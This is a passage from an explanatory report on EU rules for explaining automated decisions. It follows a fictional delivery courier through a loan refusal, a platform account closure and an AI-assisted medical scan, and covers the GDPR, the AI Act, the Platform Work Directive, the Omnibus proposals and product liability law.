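> We assessed whether you could repay €6,000 over four years. Software compared your income, commitments and payment record with those of past borrowers, and its score determined our decision. Scores like this can be wrong about people whose situation has just changed, and they don't take into account why a payment was late. Marta Rinaldi in our lending team can explain the assessment, hear your view and review the decision.

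This is the only one of the three that offers a conversation and a review. It leaves out her figures, which she needs under the GDPR, and the bank's rule about security, which belongs in an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

One letter can do the work of all three:

> We have refused your application for €6,000 over four years. An AI system scored it and no employee took part. You received 575 points. We lend from 600 points without security, or from 570 if we can take the car as security. The score compares you with past borrowers. It used your income (€1,450 a month), your time in your job (seven months), your loan repayments (€310 a month), one late payment (June 2027) and the age of your account (six years). Any one of these would have taken you past 600 points: an income of €1,800, a full year in your job, repayments under €200, or no late payment. The score can be wrong about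 people whose situation has just changed, and it ignores the reason for a late payment. If this applies to you, or if any of the facts above is wrong, you can contact Marta Rinaldi in our lending team, who will explain the assessment, listen to your view and review the decision if you ask. You can also complain to the data protection authority. This refusal does not affect your existing account.

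No court has ruled on a letter like this, but this one covers every item in the content row of the table. It also lets the courier respond by offering the car as security and by telling Marta Rinaldi that the late payment fell in the month when the delivery platform wrongly closed her account.

### Why a correct explanation can still mislead

The combined letter lists four changes that would have led to approval. A less forthcoming bank could list only one, and its letter would still be true. That bank could also choose a different way of finding the main reason.

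The bank can correctly give three different reasons for refusing the courier, depending on how it explains her score. SHAP, a widely used method, splits a score into an average score plus a contribution from each fact. If the average applicant scores 635, the courier's score, with contributions in the order of the table, is 635 − 20 − 25 − 10 − 30 + 25 = 575. The main reason for her refusal is then the late payment, which lowered her score by 30 points. If the bank instead compares her with the average approved applicant, who scores 675, the sum is 675 − 25 − 45 − 15 − 35 + 20 = 575, and the main reason is her short time in the job. If the bank looks for the listed change that adds the fewest points but still takes her past 600, the reason is her income.

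*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines the legal consequences of this ambiguity. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refusal. In an adversarial setting, the firm benefits from making its decision hard to challenge. Because many explanations fit the decision, the firm can pick the one that suits it, and the customer cannot detect the choice. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. The paper concludes that testing the decisions themselves is usually better, and that anyone unwilling to give firms this discretion should require models that people can understand directly.

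Their criticism applies to the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice later suggested could be enough for CK. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation, one of the methods they examine. The right can still be useful, because the courier can correct a wrong income figure and an authority can compare the letters a bank has sent to many applicants.

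Two of the four researchers, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, have since worked on a partial remedy, described in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses an example to show how people read a counterfactual. A bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that having more than $14,000 can't hurt. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false, and she cannot tell this from the bank's letter.

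An explanation card states the limits of a counterfactual explanation. The sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that the advice holds for any higher amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and warns that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. The paper also proves that a counterfactual carries no reliable information about the model unless it stays valid under small changes to the suggested data or to the applicant's own data.

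Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply such cards to banks as part of the documentation the AI Act requires, and that banks could use them to write Article 86 explanations. They have not yet tested whether the cards help people. The cards also address misreading more than selective disclosure, since a bank that prefers to blame the late payment could issue an accurate card about it. To prevent that, a rule would have to set the method in advance or require the bank to list every change that would have led to approval. None of the three laws expressly does either.

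### Proposals to change the GDPR rights

The data law half of the European Commission's November 2025 package would change several of these rights. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision on when firms may make them. The proposed text would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The courier's bank could then justify its instant refusals more easily, but it would still have to give her an explanation and human review.

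The Commission also wants to let firms refuse access requests that abuse the right by pursuing aims other than data protection. This could affect a refused applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities support clearer rules on abuse, but want them to depend on abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. A third change would exempt firms from giving some privacy notices. The exemption would not cover automated decision-making, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, so the courier would still get her notice.

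None of this is law yet. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Talks will begin once Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the Council's position on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention Article 22. Parliament could still bring the change back.

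Supporters mainly cite cost savings. White reports that ministers said the Council's version would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package and doesn't measure the cost of explanations. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council has been too timid, cutting little from the statute and giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

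Opponents see the bill as a loss of rights. The privacy group noyb called the original proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomes the Council's deletions but still wants the EU to reject the bill.

For people like the courier, the rule on access requests could matter more than the change to Article 22. She can accept an automated refusal from a bank if she can find out the reasons and have a person review it. But if the bank may reject her access request because she plans to use the answer in a dispute, she loses the information that the Court of Justice considered necessary for contesting the decision.

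## Informing workers who are managed by software

A delivery platform has to inform its couriers earlier and more often than a bank has to inform the loan applicants it scores. The bank has to give each applicant a general notice and, after a refusal, an explanation, while the platform has to start informing couriers before it hires them. The platform's duties come from Articles 7 to 15 of the Platform Work Directive, which EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives in consolidated form.

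The articles cover two kinds of software. Automated monitoring systems track or evaluate people's work. Automated decision-making systems take or support decisions that significantly affect those people, such as who gets an order, what it pays and whether an account stays open. Neither definition requires AI, so both trained models and simple rules, such as one that blocks every courier with a rating below 4.2, are covered.

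### What a platform must disclose in advance

Article 9 sets the content of the notices. For a monitoring system, the platform must disclose that it uses or is introducing the system, what the system tracks, why and how, and who receives the data. For a decision-making system, it must list the kinds of decision, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it closes accounts or refuses to pay. It must also list every category of decision that software takes or supports, even if the effect on couriers is small.

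The platform has to put all this in writing and in plain language, but the length and timing depend on the reader.

| Who receives it | How much | When |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | A short notice about the hiring software only | Before recruitment starts |
| Couriers | A short notice about the systems that directly affect them | By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
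| Couriers who ask for more | A detailed account of all relevant systems | On request |
| Workers' representatives | A detailed account of all relevant systems | Before use, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Authorities | A detailed account of all relevant systems | On request |

These notices partly solve a problem with the bank's letters, which is that a firm can choose whichever true reason suits it best. If a platform has already told its couriers which parameters matter most, a courier can compare her letter of reasons with the notice, and a union can compare hundreds of letters with it. However, nobody outside the platform routinely checks whether the notice is accurate. A court can order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential material, but only once there is a dispute.

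Representatives also receive more than the notices. Article 8 gives them the platform's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the platform uses. The GDPR requires firms to write this assessment but doesn't require them to share it. Under Article 10, the platform must evaluate at least every two years how its systems' decisions affect couriers. It must involve the representatives in the evaluation and send them the results. Article 13 requires the platform to consult them on decisions likely to introduce such a system or change it substantially. They may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. If the workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly.

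Rights for representatives matter because a courier alone cannot detect some unfair rules. Simet and Bacciarelli recall that in 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when the reason was illness or a strike. A courier would have noticed only that she was getting worse shifts.

Even if platforms disclose it, Article 7 bars them from using these systems to process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person is not working or offering to work, or predict whether the person will exercise rights such as joining a union.

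### Reasons and review

Article 10(5) requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Article 11 gives the courier a right to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts with her.

Only the most serious decisions, such as refusing to pay for work or closing an account, entitle a worker to same-day written reasons without having to ask.

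She can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it. Because the correction period starts when the decision is adopted, a courier who waits ten days to complain can receive a reply that is on time but comes ten days after the correction deadline. A careful platform will therefore recheck doubtful closures without waiting for a complaint. If it can no longer correct the decision, it must offer compensation.

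Business users, who fall outside Article 11, still get the notices under Article 9 and keep the rule that a human must decide.

### Where the GDPR and the AI Act stop

If a platform has a person meaningfully review its decisions, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions no longer apply, but the platform must still give workers reasons under the Platform Work Directive. The directive also gives unions rights of their own, whereas under the GDPR they can only help a member make a request.

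Self-employed couriers, whom the GDPR already protects, gain rights that labour law usually reserves for employees, such as the right to be told why they lost their work. They do not gain all of the collective rights. Under Article 15, their representatives can obtain the detailed notices and the impact assessment, but only to protect personal data. The right to be consulted under Article 13 is limited to workers' representatives.

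The AI Act adds two notices that apply in workplaces, both much less detailed. Article 26(7) requires an employer to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that they will be subject to it. Article 26(11) requires any deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people to tell them that it is using the system. A recital adds that the second notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Neither notice has to include the system's parameters, their importance or the grounds for closing an account.

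Because Article 26(7) is addressed to employers, a platform could argue that it must give that notice only to couriers with employment contracts, but Article 26(11) protects people whatever their contract. Both duties apply from 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for older systems. A platform that already sends proper Article 9 notices need only add a few lines to meet both.

### The courier's account, from hiring to review

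Suppose the courier started work in Bologna on Monday 1 March 2027 and lost her account on Monday 7 June. The table sets out the platform's duties there, and what it would have owed her in Berlin if Germany still had no law implementing the directive. If she had worked for the platform through a subcontractor, Italy would have had to give her the same level of protection.

| Moment | Bologna, under the directive | Berlin, under the GDPR alone |
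|---|---|---|
| February, before she applies | A short notice about any software that screens applicants | A general privacy notice when the platform collects her data |
| 1 March, first shift | A short notice: what the systems track, the main parameters and their importance, the grounds for closing accounts | Nothing further, if the privacy notice was complete |
| 26 April, before the platform adds location checks to its fraud software | Notice of the change to her; details to the representatives, whom it must also consult if the change is substantial | A new notice only if it will use her data for a new purpose |
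| 7 June, 10:00, the software flags three deliveries | A person must decide what happens to her account | A person must decide, unless a contract, a law or her consent permits an automated decision |
| 11:00, the account closes | Written reasons by the end of the day | Nothing, unless she asks |
| 14:00, she calls | A contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons | A person to review the case, if software decided alone |
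| 16:00, she writes to complain | A substantiated written reply by 21 June | A copy of her data by 7 July, or 7 September in a complex case; the reasons only if software decided alone |
| 21 June | Last day to correct a wrongful closure | No fixed date |

The statement due in Bologna on 7 June could be short:

> We closed your account today at 11:00. Our fraud software flagged three deliveries on 4 and 5 June because your phone was more than two kilometres from the customer when you marked each one as delivered. Irene Galli in our courier team checked the records and decided to close the account, because your contract forbids false delivery reports. You can call her until 18:00 today. You can also ask us to review the decision, and we will reply in writing within two weeks.

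The courier can reply that her phone lost its signal that weekend and ask the platform to contact the three customers. If they confirm that their food arrived, the platform must reopen the account by 21 June. She may have lost two weeks' income by then. Article 18 requires national law to offer redress for this, including compensation.

In Berlin, the courier's right to an explanation would depend on whether Irene Galli had weighed the evidence or only clicked "confirm", and the company holds the proof of which she did.

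### Who has transposed the directive

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only member states to meet the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on EUobserver's count. Simet and Bacciarelli's list did not include Lithuania.

About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. According to Haász, Malta and Cyprus already had rules giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met parts of the directive. These partial measures may not help a courier find out why she lost her account, since a rule on employment status doesn't show how the software scored her.

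The Commission usually sends a letter of formal notice next. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes a round of such letters, sent in September over other directives, that gave governments two months to respond. Fines come much later, if at all. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that the Court of Justice fined Spain €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, for being late with a directive on work-life balance.

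Unions also fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law, Stawiska writes. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

A courier in one of the other 23 states keeps her GDPR rights and whatever national law gives her. In Germany, for example, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technical equipment that monitors staff, which helps couriers who have an employment contract and a works council. Now that the deadline has passed, EU law also requires national courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. A worker who loses money because her government failed to transpose a clear right can also sue the state for damages. Relying on either of these takes a lawyer and a lot of time, so for most couriers the GDPR is the practical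 route.

### How the GDPR route has worked

Drivers tested that route in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. On 4 April 2023 the city's Court of Appeal ruled in three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, all the drivers belonged to a British union except one, who was based in Portugal, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported them.

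In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without hearing their side. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court found no proof that these investigations were much more than symbolic. For example, Uber could not point to cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block before making its final decision.

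In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) calls the three judgments a partial victory. The court told the companies to disclose the factors behind their decisions and, in general terms, the weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions and refused one driver's request. Metikoš finds the court's reading of the GDPR's wording unconvincing and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 had granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš points out that people can need an explanation just as much when an employee makes the final decision but relies mostly on an algorithm.

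A company can also answer a data request without being much help. In the Ola case, the company had sent drivers some of their data as PDF files, and WageIndicator notes that the court did not accept PDF as a structured, machine-readable format. Article 9 of the directive addresses this problem by requiring platforms to provide free tools for transferring work data, including ratings.

The Uber drivers' dispute continued after they won in court. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers. Uber owed them €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain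 AI firing of drivers*.

Complaints to a regulator can lead to far larger sums, but the money goes to the state. The €825 million fine that the Dutch authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 stemmed from a 2020 complaint in France on behalf of 171 drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the conduct from 2018 to 2022 and lists two breaches: automated decisions without human involvement and insufficient information about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that received the complaint, adds that two earlier fines, of €10 million and €290 million, dealt with other parts of that complaint.

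Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate, and says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). The regulator wanted human review, but it could also weaken drivers' claims to an explanation. On the Amsterdam court's reading, drivers lose the right to an explanation once the review is genuine, although the later SCHUFA judgment lets them argue that they keep it where the reviewer relies heavily on a score. Under the directive, Uber would owe drivers written reasons whether or not they keep that right.

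In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, €2.6 million because it had not properly informed riders about how its system scored them and had no procedure for them to get a person to intervene or to contest a decision. A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive, but Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in 2023. By then the authority had opened a second investigation, after a rider died in a traffic accident during a delivery and the system sent him a message closing his account. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, ordered it to rewrite the messages riders receive when it blocks them, and banned it from using their facial recognition data.

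In these cases, the GDPR was strict enough to catch crude automation, but it worked slowly, and the drivers needed a union, a non-profit or a regulator to get results. The directive requires same-day reasons and sets two-week limits, which could most help couriers who would never have gone to court.

### Should every workplace have these rules?

By August 2027 the courier has left the platform for a job in a warehouse, where software sets her targets and ranks her against her colleagues. An ordinary warehouse is not a digital labour platform, so Articles 7 to 15 no longer protect her. The simplest argument for extending them is that software manages her in much the same way as before, and only the type of employer has changed.

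In December 2025, a large majority of the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission doesn't have to follow such a request, but it must give reasons if it declines. The same month, it began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. It planned to propose the Act by the end of 2026.

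Employers' organisations, led by BusinessEurope, argue that existing law is enough and that another layer of rules would add cost and confusion. They have a point about notices. From December 2027, the AI Act will require a warehouse to tell its staff about any new high-risk system and to explain, on request, significant decisions based on the system's output. A 2002 EU directive already requires larger employers to consult workers' representatives on substantial changes to the organisation of work. In most countries, national employment law would also require the warehouse to justify dismissing an employee, but a self-employed courier could not count on that protection.

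The employers' complaint about duplication is weaker for everyday decisions short of dismissal, such as those on targets, shifts and bonuses. No existing EU law gives a worker's representatives a clear right to know the parameters behind these decisions and their relative importance, or gives the worker a right to a reply within two weeks. The AI Act also excludes simple rule-based software and most systems that were in service before its start date. An extension limited to these gaps would answer part of the complaint, especially if one notice could satisfy both laws.

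Spain and Italy have already tried broader rules. Since 2021, Spanish employers in every industry have had to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. Italy went further in 2022 by requiring employers to inform individual workers about automated systems that make decisions or monitor them, but in 2023 it narrowed the duty to fully automated systems. An Italian warehouse can therefore avoid giving this notice by having a supervisor make the final decision, but an Italian delivery platform no longer can.

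## Documenting AI that is part of a regulated product

The maker of a medical scanner must give information mainly to inspectors and the hospital that buys the scanner, and very little to the patient. EU product safety law has followed this pattern for decades, and the AI Act copies it for high-risk systems. By contrast, a bank must explain its decision to the loan applicant, and a delivery platform must give its reasons to the courier.

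### How product safety law makes a maker transparent

Each product law sets essential requirements, which describe in general terms what a safe product must achieve. The manufacturer identifies the risks, removes those it can and warns users about the rest. If it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, authorities presume the product meets the requirements those standards cover.

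The technical file records the design, the tests and the risk analysis. Before the manufacturer can attach the CE marking, it must complete a conformity assessment. It can often assess a low-risk product itself, but for a riskier one it usually needs a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has authorised. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the file for the authorities, usually for ten years.

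For physical hazards, it hardly matters that users never see the file. A lift passenger needs a safe lift and would gain little from reading the cable calculations.

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, and Annex IV lists the contents. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to give them instructions. Neither article entitles the person whom the system assesses to any information.

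Graux and colleagues warn that conventional conformity checks may not work well for human rights. An engineer can test whether a cable holds, but the result of a fairness test for software depends on which groups and errors the tester compares.

### One scan reader under two laws

Suppose a company launches software in September 2028 that marks possible tumours on chest CT scans for a radiologist. By then, the AI Act's high-risk rules will already cover regulated products. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the software belongs to class IIb, the second-highest risk class, so the maker needs a notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains that this requirement also makes the software a high-risk AI system. The document is a set of non-binding answers that national device authorities issued jointly with the AI Act's board of member states.

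The table compares the main items that each law requires in the file and in the instructions.

| Document | Item | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Description, version, intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| File | Software design | Yes | Yes, with the main design choices and what the model optimises for |
| File | Risk management | Health and safety | Also fundamental rights |
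| File | Plan for monitoring after sale | Yes | Yes |
| File | Clinical evaluation; weighing of benefits against risks | Yes | No |
| File | Origin, labelling and cleaning of training data | No such item | Yes |
| File | Assessment of human oversight | No such item | Yes |
| Instructions | Maker's details, intended purpose, known risks | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions | Performance | Yes | Yes, with accuracy metrics and, where appropriate, results for particular groups |
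| Instructions | Suitable patients, contra-indications, clinical benefits | Yes | No |
| Instructions | How to report a serious incident | Yes | No |
| Instructions | Oversight measures; how to collect and read the logs | No such item | Yes |

Article 11(2) of the AI Act calls for a single file covering both laws, so the maker doesn't have to write the shared items twice. The Medical Device Coordination Group also strongly encourages makers to combine their procedures, as long as they still meet every requirement of each law.

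One set of instructions can also serve both laws. Part of it might read as follows, with invented figures:

> This software is for radiologists reading chest CT scans of adults. Do not use it for patients who have had part of a lung removed. In tests it found 93% of nodules of 6 mm or more. In patients under 40, who supplied 3% of the training scans, it found 84%. Read the whole scan before you look at the software's marks. Keep the log for at least six months. Report any serious incident to us and to the health authority.

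The warning about lung surgery and the line on reporting incidents come from the MDR. The result for younger patients, the reading order and the log come from the AI Act. The overall detection rate helps meet the requirements of both. Doctors also need to know what the software's marks mean, and the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose could help, since one of their two examples concerns a medical diagnosis.

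The MDR requires instructions for the user, meaning any health professional or lay person who uses the device, while the AI Act requires them for the deployer, here the hospital. A diabetic who wears an AI-enabled glucose monitor at home is a user but not a deployer, because her use is personal. She will normally find the AI Act information in the same leaflet, but it is written with a professional organisation in mind.

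A notified body does not necessarily read every file either. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply to class IIb devices. The notified body must examine at least one representative device from each group before it issues a certificate, so it could certify the maker without opening the scan reader's file.

### What the Omnibus does about the overlap

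Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the product rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

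The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the technical file and the instructions, and its rules on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

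That list leaves out the duties of deployers. Suppose the warehouse where the courier now works buys a robot that uses AI to avoid hitting people. Before the Omnibus, Article 26(7), which also covers software for managing staff, would have required her employer to tell her and her representatives about it. Article 26 no longer applies to the robot, and the Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, so nothing in the new arrangement replaces that notice. Other workplace safety law still requires the employer to inform staff about dangerous equipment, but not specifically about its AI.

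The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count. According to a recital, the old definition was unclear and might have made too many systems high-risk.

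Suppose a CT scanner has two AI components. One limits the radiation dose, so it is a safety component. The other suggests the order in which to scan the day's patients. If it only saves the staff time, it is not a safety component, and its maker does not have to provide an Annex IV file or Article 13 instructions for it. But if it ranks patients by urgency, it is a safety component, because a failure could delay the scan of someone with a brain haemorrhage. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines take the same approach, so calling a component a "performance optimiser" will not exempt it if it can realistically cause physical harm. The new definition does not affect the tumour software, which is a medical device in its own right.

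For products that stay in Section A, the new Article 2(13) offers a narrower remedy. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, that specify which AI Act requirements may be set aside in favour of a product law. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well on the point concerned, and the overall level of protection must not fall. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object. The acts can cover most provider duties, including the file and the instructions, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

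For the scan reader, the reduction in documentation will probably be modest. The Commission could lift requirements that appear in both laws, but one file can already meet those. It has little basis for lifting the requirements on training data and human oversight, because the Medical Device Coordination Group says that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. Manufacturers may benefit more from certainty about which document satisfies which law.

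### Should more sectors follow machinery?

Medical devices are the next candidate for Section B. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them there as part of a wider reform of device law, and in March 2026 Parliament backed the move by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. The Council wanted both sets of rules to keep applying side by side, and its position prevailed in the Omnibus, as the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe acknowledges. The reform of device law is still under negotiation. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

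Manufacturers argue that a device's AI risks cannot be separated from its clinical risks. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026), who works for MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety under device law, and Olbrechts says a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. Olbrechts wants the AI Act's requirements written into device law, so that the notified bodies that know the devices would assess compliance.

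However, the AI Act doesn't require a separate procedure. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that Article 43(3) already provides for one integrated assessment, and it thinks developers would face the same requirements in either section. It worries about capacity, because notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act and it expected the procedures to start only in early 2027. The final Omnibus eases this problem by letting existing device bodies assess AI on certain conditions, but they must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

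Team-NB's view that the section makes no difference to developers holds only if the Commission transfers every requirement. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply to medical devices only where a further Commission act extended them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Olbrechts concedes that this could leave a period when neither regime clearly applies, and asks the Commission to act quickly. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband warns against a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of the whole sector from the AI Act. Neither the TÜV-Verband nor MedTech Europe is neutral, since the TÜV-Verband's members earn money from testing products and MedTech Europe's members save money when they need fewer tests.

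The two methods differ most if the Commission is late. If the delegated acts under Article 2(13) are late, makers have to follow both laws in full, which costs them money. If the acts for a Section B product are late, the AI Act's requirements no longer apply and nothing has replaced them, so patients or workers bear the risk. Late standards have already delayed the high-risk rules once, which is a reason to keep devices in Section A and remove duplicates one at a time.

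Moving medical devices to Section B would also remove the hospital's duties, as moving machinery removed the employer's. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it is poorly suited to requiring hospitals to assign trained staff to oversee the software or to keep its logs. Read literally, the rule for Section B would even remove the AI Act's duty to tell patients they are talking to a chatbot, if the chatbot is a high-risk device.

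### What reaches the patient

In October 2028, a hospital in Bologna scans the chest of the courier, a 34-year-old with a persistent cough. Neither the software nor the radiologist finds anything abnormal. In June 2029, another scan shows a tumour.

The hospital had the software's instructions, including the 84% figure for patients under 40, but the patient has no right to see them. The AI Act's right to an explanation and its notice about decision-making systems cover only Annex III systems. Because a radiologist read the scan, she can't easily rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either. She can get a copy of her scan and of any data the software produced about her, but not the test results that would help her judge what the lack of an alert meant.

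In Italy, a 2025 law entitles patients to know that their care involves AI, though a hospital can comply without giving any figures. In countries without such a rule, a hospital may not have to mention the software at all, unless the general duty to inform patients before treatment covers it.

Product law informs some patients directly. Under the MDR, a person with an implant receives a card that identifies it, and the makers of implants and of the riskiest devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, written for patients too where relevant. The EU could extend this requirement to AI that helps diagnose patients. This would cost little because the maker already has the information in its file.

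Software that ranks emergency patients is both a medical device and on the Annex III list, so those patients can argue that they have a right to an explanation. The Omnibus makes such software follow the device procedure for its conformity assessment but does not mention this right. The Medical Device Coordination Group does not treat devices that hospitals make for their own use under the MDR's exemption as high-risk merely because they are devices, since no notified body checks them. A hospital that writes its own scan reader under that exemption therefore need not write an AI Act file for it.

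### Getting the file through a court

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a way to obtain a product's technical documentation. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, expressly including software, that reach the market after that date. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by software.

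Under Article 9, a person who sues for compensation can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, which is less than proving it. The courier could present both scans and a doctor's opinion that the tumour was already visible on the first. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. The maker may also ask for evidence from her if it shows that it needs it for its defence.

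If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the software was defective. The maker can rebut this presumption. The courier must also prove her injury and its link to the defect, although the court presumes the link if the injury is typical of such a defect. Even when the maker discloses everything, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A recital gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of that complexity.

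When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers how the maker presented it, including its instructions. The instructions may therefore count against the courier even though she never saw them, because the maker can argue that it disclosed the lower detection rate for younger patients. She can reply that 84% was too low for a product sold for use on adults of any age. She would need the test results to make that argument well, and Article 9 lets her ask for them.

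The MDR offers another route. If an authority has reason to believe that a device caused harm, it must help the injured patient, on request, to obtain the manufacturer's documentation, unless national law leaves such disclosure to court proceedings.

Both routes target the maker, but the log showing what the software did on the day of the courier's scan is probably on the hospital's servers. The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would also have let courts order users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. To get any of the log beyond her own data, the courier would have to rely on Italian rules of procedure.

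## Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a shop's chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, yet in some EU countries a hospital may use software to read a patient's scan without telling her. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Its four duties let people know that AI is present or that it made what they are looking at, but they do not entitle anyone to the reasons for a decision.

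| Duty | Who bears it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider, through the system's design | The fact is obvious; crime-fighting systems, unless the public uses them to report crimes |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-made audio, images, video and text | Provider | Help with standard editing; no substantial change to the user's material; crime-fighting systems |
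| Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them | Deployer | Lawful crime-fighting systems |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Crime-fighting uses; a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works; text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

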